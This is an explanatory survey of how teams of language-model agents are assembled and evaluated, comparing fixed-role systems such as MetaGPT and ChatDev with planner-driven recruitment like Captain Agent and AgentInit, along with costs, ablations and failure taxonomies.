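# Role-based orchestration and bottom-up team selection in multi-agent language-model systems

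## Two ways to put together a team of language-model agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop, with instructions, a memory and often tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, so it can take several steps towards a goal and adjust each step to the result of the last. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts of an agent the model and the harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the records. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Providers usually charge by the token, so a token count also measures what an agent's work costs.

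Several agents working on one task form a team, or multi-agent system. Many teams have an orchestrator, which is an agent or ordinary program that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In other teams, all the members answer the same question, and an aggregation rule such as a majority vote turns their answers into one. Both kinds of team need a way to choose their members. In the top-down approach, a designer or planning agent decides which roles the task needs, then creates or recruits agents to fill them. The bottom-up approach starts with a pool of candidates and selects a few based on evidence of how they behave, alone or together. The practical questions are which approach produces more reliable teams and whether either is worth its cost compared with using one good agent.

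People build teams of agents for several reasons. Agents can work at the same time, so ten of them can search ten archives in roughly the time one agent needs for one. Each agent has its own context (the text available to the model at a given moment), so material from one subtask doesn't clutter another. An agent that did not write a draft may catch errors the writer missed. Models from different developers, or agents with different documents, may also know different things. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, names cluttered contexts, parallel work and specialisation as the situations where several agents consistently beat one. It also warns that some engineers spent months on an elaborate multi-agent design, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. The guide does not include checking among the three situations. Checking is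 more useful when the checker differs more from the writer, because two copies of one model with the same information are likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

### Three meanings of "role"

Job titles are a poor guide to how much the agents on a team differ. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent workflows, describes an agent by its instruction, context, tools and model. People use the word "role" for a change to any of these.

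A persona changes only the model's instructions. A prompt that begins "You are an experienced contract lawyer" may change the tone and emphasis of the answer, but it doesn't add to the model's legal knowledge.

A role can also mean responsibility for part of the work. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested multiple team designs in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. In one, a "Fact Extractor" lists the relevant entities and constraints, a "Skeptic" looks for pitfalls, and two "Solvers" attempt an answer. Although their jobs differ, all members of the team run on the same model and receive the same full question.

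In the strongest sense, agents have different roles when they differ in model, tools or information. An agent with access to the payment records, for example, can answer questions that other agents can't, however they are prompted. Even when the models differ, choosing one by its description can mean choosing the weaker model. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B with two specialist models built on the same base, one for physics and one for chemistry. The general model did at least as well as the specialists in every scientific domain, and its lead was clearest in physics and chemistry.

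### One task, staffed twice

Suppose a firm wants to leave a 60-page supply contract early and asks what that would cost.

A top-down designer divides the request into three jobs: find the termination clauses, calculate the penalty from the payment records, and check the result against the contract. The designer writes an instruction for each job, gives the calculating agent a spreadsheet, and has each agent pass the clauses to the next. All three agents may run on the same model. The team depends on the designer's judgement of what the task needs, so if the designer forgets that an annex sets a notice period, no agent will have the job of finding it.

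In the bottom-up version, the firm has eight models to choose from and fifty old contract questions whose answers its lawyers know. Every model answers all fifty. The firm picks one of the 56 possible trios, choosing members that score well and make their mistakes on different questions. Each member then reads the whole new contract, and the firm takes the majority answer. The firm chooses the team from the models' answers to the old questions, without analysing the task. Those answers are a poor guide if the new contract is unlike the old ones, and the firm pays for three readings of the same 60 pages.

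Nothing prevents a firm from combining the two, by fixing the three jobs first and then testing all eight models on each job.

### Who decides, on what evidence, and when

Most earlier research on automatic team-building was "top-down", as Furuya and Kitagawa (2025), in *The Geometry of Dialogue*, describe it, because it let the task dictate the team. Real systems spread out over a range. Yue and colleagues sort them partly by timing: developers can settle the structure before deployment, or the system can settle it at the start of a run or revise it during the run. For evidence, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, distinguish what developers state about a model, what the model does on test questions, and what an outside judge thinks of it. Combining timing and evidence with the question of who decides gives roughly this picture:

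| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, as in the simulated software companies MetaGPT and ChatDev | Human designers | How human teams divide such work | Before any task arrives |
| Roles made to order | A planning agent | The wording of the task | At the start of each task |
| Recruitment from descriptions | A language model | What developers state about their models | Before the work |
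| Selection from test records | A search program | Candidates' past answers | Before the work, once for many tasks |
| Ratings by colleagues | The members | Contributions to the task at hand | During the work |
| Self-chosen roles | Each agent for itself | The state of the work so far | During the work |

The methods in the table differ in more than one way. A recruiter that reads descriptions selects from an existing pool, as a bottom-up method does, but it has no more evidence of how the candidates behave than a planner that invents its agents from scratch. Reliability probably depends more on the evidence a method uses, shown in the evidence column, than on its label.

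### Why nobody tests every team

Cao and colleagues choose teams of 4 from a pool of 32 models, which gives (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960 possible teams. If each member takes a different role, there are 24 ways to assign the roles within each team, and the count rises to 863,040. A pool of 32 is also tiny compared with Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, which held 2,914,945 models in July 2026 by Marjanović and colleagues' count, enough for more than four trillion pairs.

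Listing the possible combinations takes little time. *AgentInit* (2025), which scores candidate teams by formula, reports about 8.5 seconds per question to go through every combination of up to ten agents. Teams that only vote also take little computation to test. Their members answer separately, so a tester can store each model's answers once and work out any team's vote afterwards. With 100 test questions, 32 models give 3,200 answers, which are enough to work out the results for all 35,960 possible teams of four.

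Teams are harder to evaluate when members read and react to one another, because each member's answer then depends on who else is present. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the only way to judge the structure of such a team is to run the whole system on the task. One answer per member on the same 100 questions would then take over 14 million model calls, before any second round of discussion. Selection methods therefore measure candidates singly or in pairs (32 models make only 496 pairs) and use the results to infer how a larger team would do. This inference can fail, and much of the research on bottom-up selection is about how often it does.

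### Votes, repeated samples and the single agent

A team can gain accuracy through majority voting, without any conversation between its members. Suppose three members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.784 for p = 0.7. If all three fail on exactly the same questions, the vote is right only 70% of the time, so two of the members add cost but no accuracy. Error correlation measures how much models fail together. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical formula for the variance of the share of correct votes among k members, p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, where ρ is the correlation between any two members' successes. Three members have a third of the variance of one member when ρ = 0, but adding members does not reduce the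 variance when ρ = 1.

Voting is also possible with a single model. Because its output is partly random, a model can give different answers when asked the same question several times, and self-consistency takes the most frequent one. This removes occasional errors but not consistent misconceptions. The gain is large enough to distort comparisons between teams and single models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Marjanović and colleagues found that their best model scored 29.4% with one answer per question and 32.2% with a vote over five. A team that scored 31% using five answers per question would therefore beat its best possible member answering once, but lose to the same model voting over five answers.

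How good a team looks depends heavily on the single-agent baseline, the one-agent result it has to beat. The best member is harder to beat than an average one, and harder still when it gets as many samples as the team has answers. Teng and colleagues compared teams of three with three samples from the model that had done best on separate development questions. Using separate questions matters because when a model is picked for its score on the test itself, part of that score is luck.

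### What makes a comparison fair

Van Duijn and colleagues note that when a team outscores one agent, the cause may be the collaboration, the rules of communication, the better prompts that came with the roles, or the extra computing. If the team and the single agent use the same model and have the same token budget, the team's higher score can't be due to a stronger model or to using more tokens.

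Tran and Kiela ran such a test, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model spends on intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the budget, and each team divided it among its members. The questions required chaining several facts together, and the models came from three 2025 families: Qwen3, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for two debating agents and 37.6% for a planner with workers in sequence. With 100 tokens, the debating agents averaged 37.0% and the planner team 36.4%, against 29.0% for the single agent, but so small a budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

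Their explanation uses the data processing inequality from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members derive from C and pass on. The inequality gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), which means the messages can lose information about the answer that was in C but cannot add any. An ideal reader of C therefore errs no more often than an ideal reader of M.

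Unlike ideal readers, real models overlook things in long or noisy text, so a team that filters and divides the material may recover more of it than one overloaded agent. Tran and Kiela note this exception themselves. The set-up implies a second exception, because the inequality does not cover a team member that brings in information from outside C, such as from a database the single agent cannot query. The result is good evidence against splitting up a reasoning problem that fits comfortably in one context, but weaker evidence about research across hundreds of documents.

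Systems with equal token budgets also don't always use the same number of tokens. On one of the two question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% as a debating pair and 60% as a single agent, both with a budget of 500 tokens. But the Gemini models tended to produce much less visible reasoning in a single call than the budget allowed, and more across a team's several calls, which may explain part of the gap. A team that mixes models has no single model to compare against, so the sensible baseline is its best member working alone. Money is then a better common measure than tokens, because token prices differ between models.

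### What is paid once and what is paid every time

Selecting a team from a pool takes compute once, while coordinating the team takes compute on every task. Suppose selection uses S units of compute, the team then uses T per task, and a single agent would use A. Over N tasks, the team uses S/N + (T − A) more per task than the single agent. As N grows, S/N shrinks but T − A does not. For example, testing 32 models on 500 questions takes 16,000 answers, or about a sixth of an answer per task over 100,000 later tasks. A voting team of four generates three more answers per task than a single agent, or 300,000 more in all.

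Teams whose members talk to each other add coordination overhead, meaning the extra tokens, messages and time needed to work together. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange coordination messages and write summaries for handoffs. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted earlier Anthropic figures that put single agents at about 4 times the tokens of an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems at about 15 times, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

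A planning agent that recruits a new team for each request has to plan every time. For a firm that selects from test records, testing once is enough only while the pool and the tasks stay the same, so it has to decide how often to test again. New candidates arrive quickly. Marjanović and colleagues counted more than 150,000 new models on Hugging Face in the two months their paper spent in review.

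## MetaGPT and ChatDev, where roles are fixed in advance

MetaGPT and ChatDev take a short request for a program, such as "Create a snake game", and return code. Both date from 2023 and imitate a software company. Their human designers chose the roles and the order of work in advance, whereas a later planner such as Captain Agent writes new roles for each task. The original tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. The two systems still matter because they can be used to study what a role adds, and because outside researchers have since studied how they fail.

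### One request through MetaGPT

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled MetaGPT on standard operating procedures, the written routines that firms use to divide work and check handovers. Its five roles are product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer, who tests the code. Each role has a prompt that states its goal and constraints. Some roles also have their own tools. For example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code.

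Suppose the request is for a colour meter, a desktop program that shows the red, green and blue values of the colour under the mouse pointer. The work then goes through five steps:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document. Hong and colleagues print one that covers the goals (accurate values that update as the pointer moves), what users will want to do, and how existing programs such as ColorZilla compare.
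2. The architect turns the requirements into a system design, which names the Python libraries, the files and the interfaces between them. The colour meter has four files.
3. The project manager turns the design into a task list, with one task per file.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The QA engineer writes tests and looks for bugs.

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents and diagrams in a fixed format instead of chatting. Each agent posts its documents to a shared message pool and subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect, for example, follows the product manager's documents and can ignore the tester's. An agent starts work once everything it depends on is in the pool. Hong and colleagues say that free conversation between agents can include irrelevant small talk, and they compare it to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

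In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it, and they missed errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write and run unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its own earlier attempts, then tries again, up to three times.

The loop can catch only the errors that the tests check for. In the printed example, one of the QA engineer's tests checks that the colour picker starts as black, and the other stores a colour in it and reads the colour back. Neither would fail if the program couldn't read colours from the screen. The test file would not run as printed, because the line that imports the colour picker is commented out. The example also seems to combine two runs, since the request at its start is for a drawing program.

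### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into three phases (design, coding and testing) and splits these into five subtasks. Two agents discuss each subtask. The instructor says what to do, and the assistant proposes a solution. The agents' roles include chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. In code review, the reviewer may point out an unfinished function, which the programmer then completes. The conversation ends when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

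Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase. This keeps each agent's context short, but later agents can't see why an earlier pair rejected an option.

To keep the assistant from guessing, ChatDev also lets it swap roles with the instructor before answering and ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination". Missing details of this kind were common. In the testing phase, 45.76% of the errors came from modules that Python couldn't find.

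### What the builders measured

Each group of builders tested its system against the other's, and each found its own better.

| Tested by | Measure | One agent (GPT-Engineer) | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Executability, graded from 1 to 4 | not tested | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| | Manual corrections per program | not tested | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| | Tokens per program | not tested | 19,292 | 31,255 |
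| Qian and colleagues | Programs that run | 35.8% | 88.0% | 41.5% |
| | Combined quality score, from 0 to 1 | 0.142 | 0.395 | 0.152 |
| | Tokens per program | 7,183 | 22,949 | 29,279 |

Hong and colleagues used seven requests from their own collection of 70, and people graded the results. MetaGPT took 541 seconds per program and ChatDev 762. MetaGPT used more tokens in total but fewer per line of code (124 versus 249), because its programs were more than three times as long. Using fewer tokens per line is a doubtful advantage, since a longer program is not necessarily better. On all 70 requests, a version of MetaGPT without the repair loop averaged 3.36 for executability and cost $1.12 per program.

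Qian and colleagues built a set of 1,200 requests and ran every system on GPT-3.5. Their quality score multiplies three numbers: the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that run, and a measure of how similar the code is to the request. For ChatDev, this gives 0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953. The score doesn't measure whether a program does what the user asked, so a snake game that opens but doesn't respond to the keyboard could still score well. Human judges also compared programs in pairs and preferred ChatDev's to MetaGPT's 88% of the time.

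The choice of model may explain part of the conflict. When Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on five requests, it scored 3.8 for executability with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The comparison with one agent is uneven because GPT-Engineer worked in a single pass, used less than a third of ChatDev's tokens, and was not given the rest to run and repair its code.

MetaGPT also set records on two public benchmarks of short Python problems. With GPT-4, it solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP on the first submission. Hong and colleagues compared the HumanEval result with the 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 alone. But when they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged 72.4%, and 81.2% once a simple script separated the code from the rest of each reply. MetaGPT's lead falls from 18.9 points to 4.7 if the 81.2% figure is used.

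The repair loop accounts for 4.2 of those points. Without it, MetaGPT would score 81.7%, half a point above a single call to GPT-4. The five roles and their documents therefore added almost nothing on HumanEval, though its short problems leave little for a product manager or an architect to do. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, that it is often hard to tell whether an agent improved because of its framework or a better model.

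### Removing the roles

An ablation removes part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Hong and colleagues ran one on MetaGPT's roles, using two programming tasks:

| Roles present | Executability (1 to 4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
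| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The engineer alone produced programs that didn't work at all, while the full group cost about 50% more and produced flawless ones. However, the ablation covered only two tasks and never varied the QA engineer.

The experimental design also has a more basic problem: each role adds a document and a step, so removing the architect also removes the system design. The experiment has no comparison with one engineer who writes the requirements, the design and the task list before coding. Without that comparison, the results could equally mean that planning helps or that having separate planners helps.

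ChatDev's ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of roles, because Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from the prompts and kept all the steps. Quality fell from 0.395 to 0.221, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Removing the clarifying questions lowered quality less, to 0.309.

The deleted text contained more than job titles, though. One programmer's description included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote programs that worked only from the command line. A reviewer found more bugs when instructed to look carefully for them. An agent with no job title could receive both instructions. The ablation shows that GPT-3.5 needed specific instructions, and roles were one way to supply them.

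Qian and colleagues also stopped the process early to see what each step added. Quality rose from 0.251 after the first draft of the code to 0.369 after the step that fills in unfinished parts, then only to 0.372 after review and 0.395 after testing. Review raised the share of programs that ran from 74% to 81%, and testing, which uses error messages from real runs, raised it to 88%.

The 2023 tests are therefore decent evidence that detailed instructions help, as do steps that complete and run the code, but much weaker evidence for dividing those instructions among several agents.

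### What a role adds with newer models

The clearest recent test of roles, *TeamLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used open-ended planning tasks. It borrowed four roles from Meredith Belbin's theory of human teams: a co-ordinator, a "plant" who comes up with ideas, an evaluator and an implementer. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were given ten scenarios about the future, each with six steps, from identifying challenges to writing an action plan. Trained human raters scored the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

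Averaged over the ten models, a single model scored 113.5 out of a possible 186, and a team scored 127.5. When Wang and colleagues removed the roles and kept the same number of members, scores fell but stayed above those of a single model. Part of the gain therefore came from the roles and part from having several contributions. A team called the model five times at each step, but Wang and colleagues don't compare the teams with a single model that had five attempts or five rounds of revision.

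The teams gained most when generating ideas and developing the final plan, where raters rewarded detail and originality. They gained less when narrowing a list of challenges to one problem. The two DeepSeek models did worse as teams on the fifth step, ranking solutions by a set of criteria, which comes closest to having a right answer. Different points of view probably help more when a task rewards variety than when it has one correct answer.

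On questions with a correct answer, a prompt can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to expertise. In Hong and colleagues' runs of plain GPT-3.5, a short instruction to reply only in Python raised the HumanEval score from 35.7% to 57.7%. The same instruction raised GPT-4's score from 72.4% to 80.0%, but using a script to extract the code from its answers, without any instruction, raised the score slightly more. For GPT-4, at least, the instruction seems to have helped by changing the format of the answers. If an "expert Python engineer" prompt happened to fix the format, the persona would appear to have improved the programming.

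Marjanović and colleagues compared Llama models and found that even specialist training gave no advantage, so a job title alone is unlikely to make a model an expert.

### One agent doing every job

If all the roles run on the same model, one agent could play them in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) studies this single-agent version, which keeps the workflow but runs it as one long conversation. At each step, a program adds the next role's instructions to the conversation, and the model's reply stays there for the next role to read.

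The paper proves that a team and a single agent can be equivalent. Let h be the record so far and p the prompt for the next role. A team member running on model b draws its reply from the distribution b(· | p, h). If a single agent gives the same model the same p and h, its reply has the same distribution. Both versions then add the reply to the record, so by induction their complete transcripts have the same distribution.

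The proof assumes that tools return the same results for the same inputs, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible record, and that both versions generate text deterministically or with the same random numbers.

One agent can also use less computation than several. A KV cache stores a model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, so an agent that continues a conversation can reuse them. Suppose five roles each add 2,000 tokens to a record that all of them read. Without a shared cache, five separate agents process 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + 8,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 tokens. One agent processes each addition once, for a total of 10,000 tokens. The saving disappears if the agents have no text in common.

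The experiments covered coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The single agent performed about as well as teams whose agents all used the same model, and it cost less. Automatic design programs produced these teams, so the experiments didn't directly test MetaGPT or ChatDev.

The proof also assumes that every role sees the whole record, whereas MetaGPT's agents read only the documents they subscribe to, and ChatDev's pairs receive only earlier solutions. A single agent playing every role would see more. The extra context could help it understand the design when programming, but may make it too quick to accept the programmer's reasoning when reviewing.

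*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also introduces OneFlow, a program that searches for workflows suited to one agent. One model proposes a design and a second tries to make it cheaper. OneFlow scores the result as αP − βC, where P is performance, C is cost, and α and β are their weights. It favours fewer roles with longer prompts, and it matched the accuracy of other automatic designs at lower cost. This fits ChatDev's ablation, in which the content of the instructions mattered a great deal.

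One agent can't reproduce a team whose members run on different models. In a pilot test, a single model did match one automatically designed team that combined GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one team is too few to say much about mixed teams.

### How teams with fixed roles fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an outside study of failures in seven open-source frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Expert annotators began with 150 traces, which are complete records of a team's run and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They developed categories of failure from the traces instead of starting with a list.

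Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model used the finished definitions to label more than 1,600 traces, and its kappa against the human experts was 0.77. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

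| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
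| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the work (23.5%) | Checking it incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking it partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Disobeying a role specification made up only 1.5% of failures, while repeating finished steps and not knowing when to stop together made up 28.1%. Clearer role specifications would not fix either of these two larger problems, but better records of what the team has done and clearer rules for stopping might.

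Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework, but the frameworks were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. ChatDev produced a correct program for 33.3% of a set of programming requests. In its builders' earlier tests, 88% of its programs ran. The models and requests differed, but much of the gap is probably because a program can run and still be wrong.

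On the same programming requests, MetaGPT had fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but more failures in checking. This fits their designs, since MetaGPT's fixed documents leave less room for agents to misunderstand each other, and ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing.

Other researchers have applied the 14 modes consistently. For *Aegis* (2025), a dataset of 9,533 runs with planted errors, three experts sorted a sample of runs into the modes and agreed with a kappa of 0.85. However, planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

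The list also misses many problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, based on research papers and on problems that developers reported on GitHub. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belong to types with no counterpart among the 14 modes. In a direct check of 50 failures, 78% fit none of the modes. The GitHub reports include trouble with building, connecting and maintaining systems, which is unlikely to show up in traces of finished teams at work. The 14 modes do make finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

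Some of the failure modes also depend on how the teams work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that represent different people and hold private information. Each agent keeps its own context, so there is no equivalent of repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations. These three modes account for 20.7% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted, so the percentages in the table describe teams with a shared workspace, like those in MetaGPT and ChatDev.

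### How far repairs helped ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, using GPT-4o. They first rewrote the prompts so that only the superior in a pair of agents could end a conversation, because in some traces the other agent had ended it before the pair had dealt with all the requirements. In the new prompts, they also instructed the agents that check code to look for unusual cases specific to the task.

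The second repair changed the structure of the original chain, which moves forward through its phases and then stops. In the new version, work can go back for another round. The process ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the team has dealt with every review comment, or when the process reaches a limit on rounds.

| Version of ChatDev | Programming requests | HumanEval |
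|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The original scores 25.0% here and 33.3% above because this experiment used an earlier version of the set of programming requests. Of the 32 requests, the original produced correct programs for 8 and the two repaired versions for 11 and 13, so even the better version failed on most of them. With so few requests, chance could account for some of the improvement, especially the difference between the two repairs.

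The repairs also make it harder to tell whether roles help. The better prompts changed both each role's authority and the instructions for checking. The new structure kept the roles and gave the team more chances to correct its work, which uses more tokens. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same checks and the same number of rounds.

### Are errors easier to find?

One argument for fixed roles, independent of benchmark scores, is that people can follow the work. Qian and colleagues argue that ChatDev's chain lets users examine intermediate solutions and identify possible problems. In MetaGPT, if the colour meter can't read colours from the screen, a developer can look for that feature in the requirements, then the design, then the code, and start repairs at the first place it is missing. Because the roles stay the same from one request to the next, the developer can also see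 whether the architect's documents repeatedly cause problems, which is harder when a planner invents new roles each time.

Finding an error in a real trace is harder than this example suggests. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents tools for testing teams of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. Language models given the same information and definitions also sometimes identified different causes for the same failure.

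In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts marked the steps they thought had caused a failure, and they also disagreed about some of them. This is compatible with Cemri and colleagues' high agreement, because two people can agree that a team didn't check its work properly and still disagree about which agent should have caught the mistake. How far a mistake spreads also depends on which agents read whose work, an effect that later experiments on team structures measured.

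Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users of MetaGPT have difficulty interrupting an agent or restarting from a chosen point, so a developer who finds a mistake in the design may have to run the whole process again.

Much of this defence also applies to a single agent that writes requirements, a design and a task list in the same order, since a developer can read those documents just as easily. Using separate agents adds a limit on what each one has seen. If MetaGPT's architect never received the tester's document, the developer can rule that document out as the cause of a bad design. In a single agent's long conversation, any earlier passage could have influenced the design.

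## Captain Agent, a planner that recruits agents for each task

MetaGPT's product manager, architect and engineer suit a request for a program, but they would be of little use for a chemistry problem or a question about a video. A system that has to handle all of these can have a planning agent write new roles for each task. *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. Its planner drafts a list of agents, each with a prompt, a description, tools and suggestions for the task. It also drafts a plan that assigns every step to an agent. One observer agent criticises the list and another criticises the plan, and the planner revises both for up to three rounds before any work starts.

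In one example, where the task was to write the game Tetris, the planner proposed only programmers when it worked without the observers, but added experts in game design, interface design and testing when it had them. The observers had a small effect on scores, though. In the main test, GPT-4 wrote stories that each had to include the answers to five trivia questions. On 20 of these stories, AutoAgents included 90% of the answers with the observers and 87% without them, a difference of three answers out of 100. On all 100 stories, it included 82.0%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt and 79.9% for an earlier method of generating expert roles.

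AutoAgents can adjust its plan during the task, but it chooses its agents before any of them starts work. Captain Agent, from 2024, can also change the team during the task.

### How Captain Agent forms a team

In *Adaptive In-Conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed Captain Agent to build a team for one subtask at a time. If it received the request from the firm that wants to leave its supply contract early, Captain Agent would make a plan and name a first subtask, such as finding every clause about termination. It would then list and describe the roles this subtask needs, such as a specialist in reading commercial contracts.

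Captain Agent then looks for suitable agents in a library. A program converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the agents and tools whose descriptions are closest to the role's. A language model then picks the best of the retrieved agents or answers "None". If no agent suits a role, Captain Agent generates one by combining a name and a list of skills with standard instructions on reasoning, coding and group conversation. It also stores the finished team so it can call the same agents again later in the task without rebuilding them.

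The members work on the subtask in a group chat, where another model chooses who speaks next. They can write code that uses the tools, and a program runs the code and posts the result in the chat. When they finish, a reflector (another call to a language model) reads the conversation and fills in a form with the conclusion, the reasons for it, any contradictions, and whether the result needs a second check. If it does, Captain Agent starts a new conversation to verify the answer. Otherwise, Captain Agent ends the task or continues with a revised team or new instructions.

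In the contract example, the first team might report that an annex sets a notice period. Captain Agent could then include the notice period in the next subtask, even if its original plan did not mention the annex.

### Results with GPT-4

Song and colleagues tested Captain Agent on five kinds of problem, with 34 to 257 problems of each kind. Every system ran on the same version of GPT-4.

| Problems solved | GPT-4, one answer | AutoAgents | Assistant with code executor | Captain Agent |
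|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51.5% | 56.1% | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| Programming | 84.8% | 84.8% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Data analysis | 6.6% | 58.0% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Chemistry | 39.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 65.9% |
| Physics | 31.3% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 53.1% |
| All problems | 41.0% | 63.6% | 79.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 21.94% over existing multi-agent methods. But the assistant with a code executor, which is close to a single agent that can run code, came within 4.4 points of Captain Agent.

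A sixth test used GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing and other tools. Captain Agent answered 40.6% of 165 questions correctly. A three-agent team designed specifically for GAIA answered 39.4%, two questions fewer. Captain Agent's score fell to 18.2% when Song and colleagues removed its libraries of agents and tools. They had filled the agent library partly by running Captain Agent on about 20 questions from each dataset, and written the tools by hand to suit the datasets. More than half of the GAIA score therefore depended on preparation for the kinds of question in the test.

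To test whether changing the team during a task helps, Song and colleagues also had Captain Agent build one team at the start of each task and keep it. On small samples of the problems, the changing team did better in four subjects and tied in physics. In mathematics, it solved 14 of 17 problems and the static team solved 11. Over all five subjects, the difference was about eight problems out of roughly 100. This is weak evidence, because chance differences between runs may be as large. The same version of Captain Agent scored 95% on data analysis in this comparison and 82.6% in the paper's cost comparison, which used the same samples.

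Running Captain Agent on the five samples cost about $105, seven times as much as the assistant with a code executor ($15). With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, it cost $1.78 and still beat the GPT-4 assistant in four of the five subjects. Song and colleagues did not run the assistant on GPT-4o mini, so the improvement may come from the newer model rather than the team.

### Selecting from generated candidates

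Captain Agent fills each role separately, so it can end up with agents that overlap. *AgentInit* compares whole teams instead. As in AutoAgents, a planner and an observer draft the candidate agents over several rounds. Another agent then rewrites their descriptions in a standard format to make the comparison fairer.

A program forms every possible team of up to five candidates and scores each team on relevance and diversity. Relevance is the average similarity between the members' descriptions and the question, calculated from their embeddings. Diversity is the Vendi score, exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between members, scaled to add up to 1. This score is roughly the number of distinct members, so three identical descriptions score 1 and three with nothing in common score 3.

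The program drops any team that another team beats on one score and at least equals on the other. The remaining teams form a Pareto set, and a language model chooses one of them.

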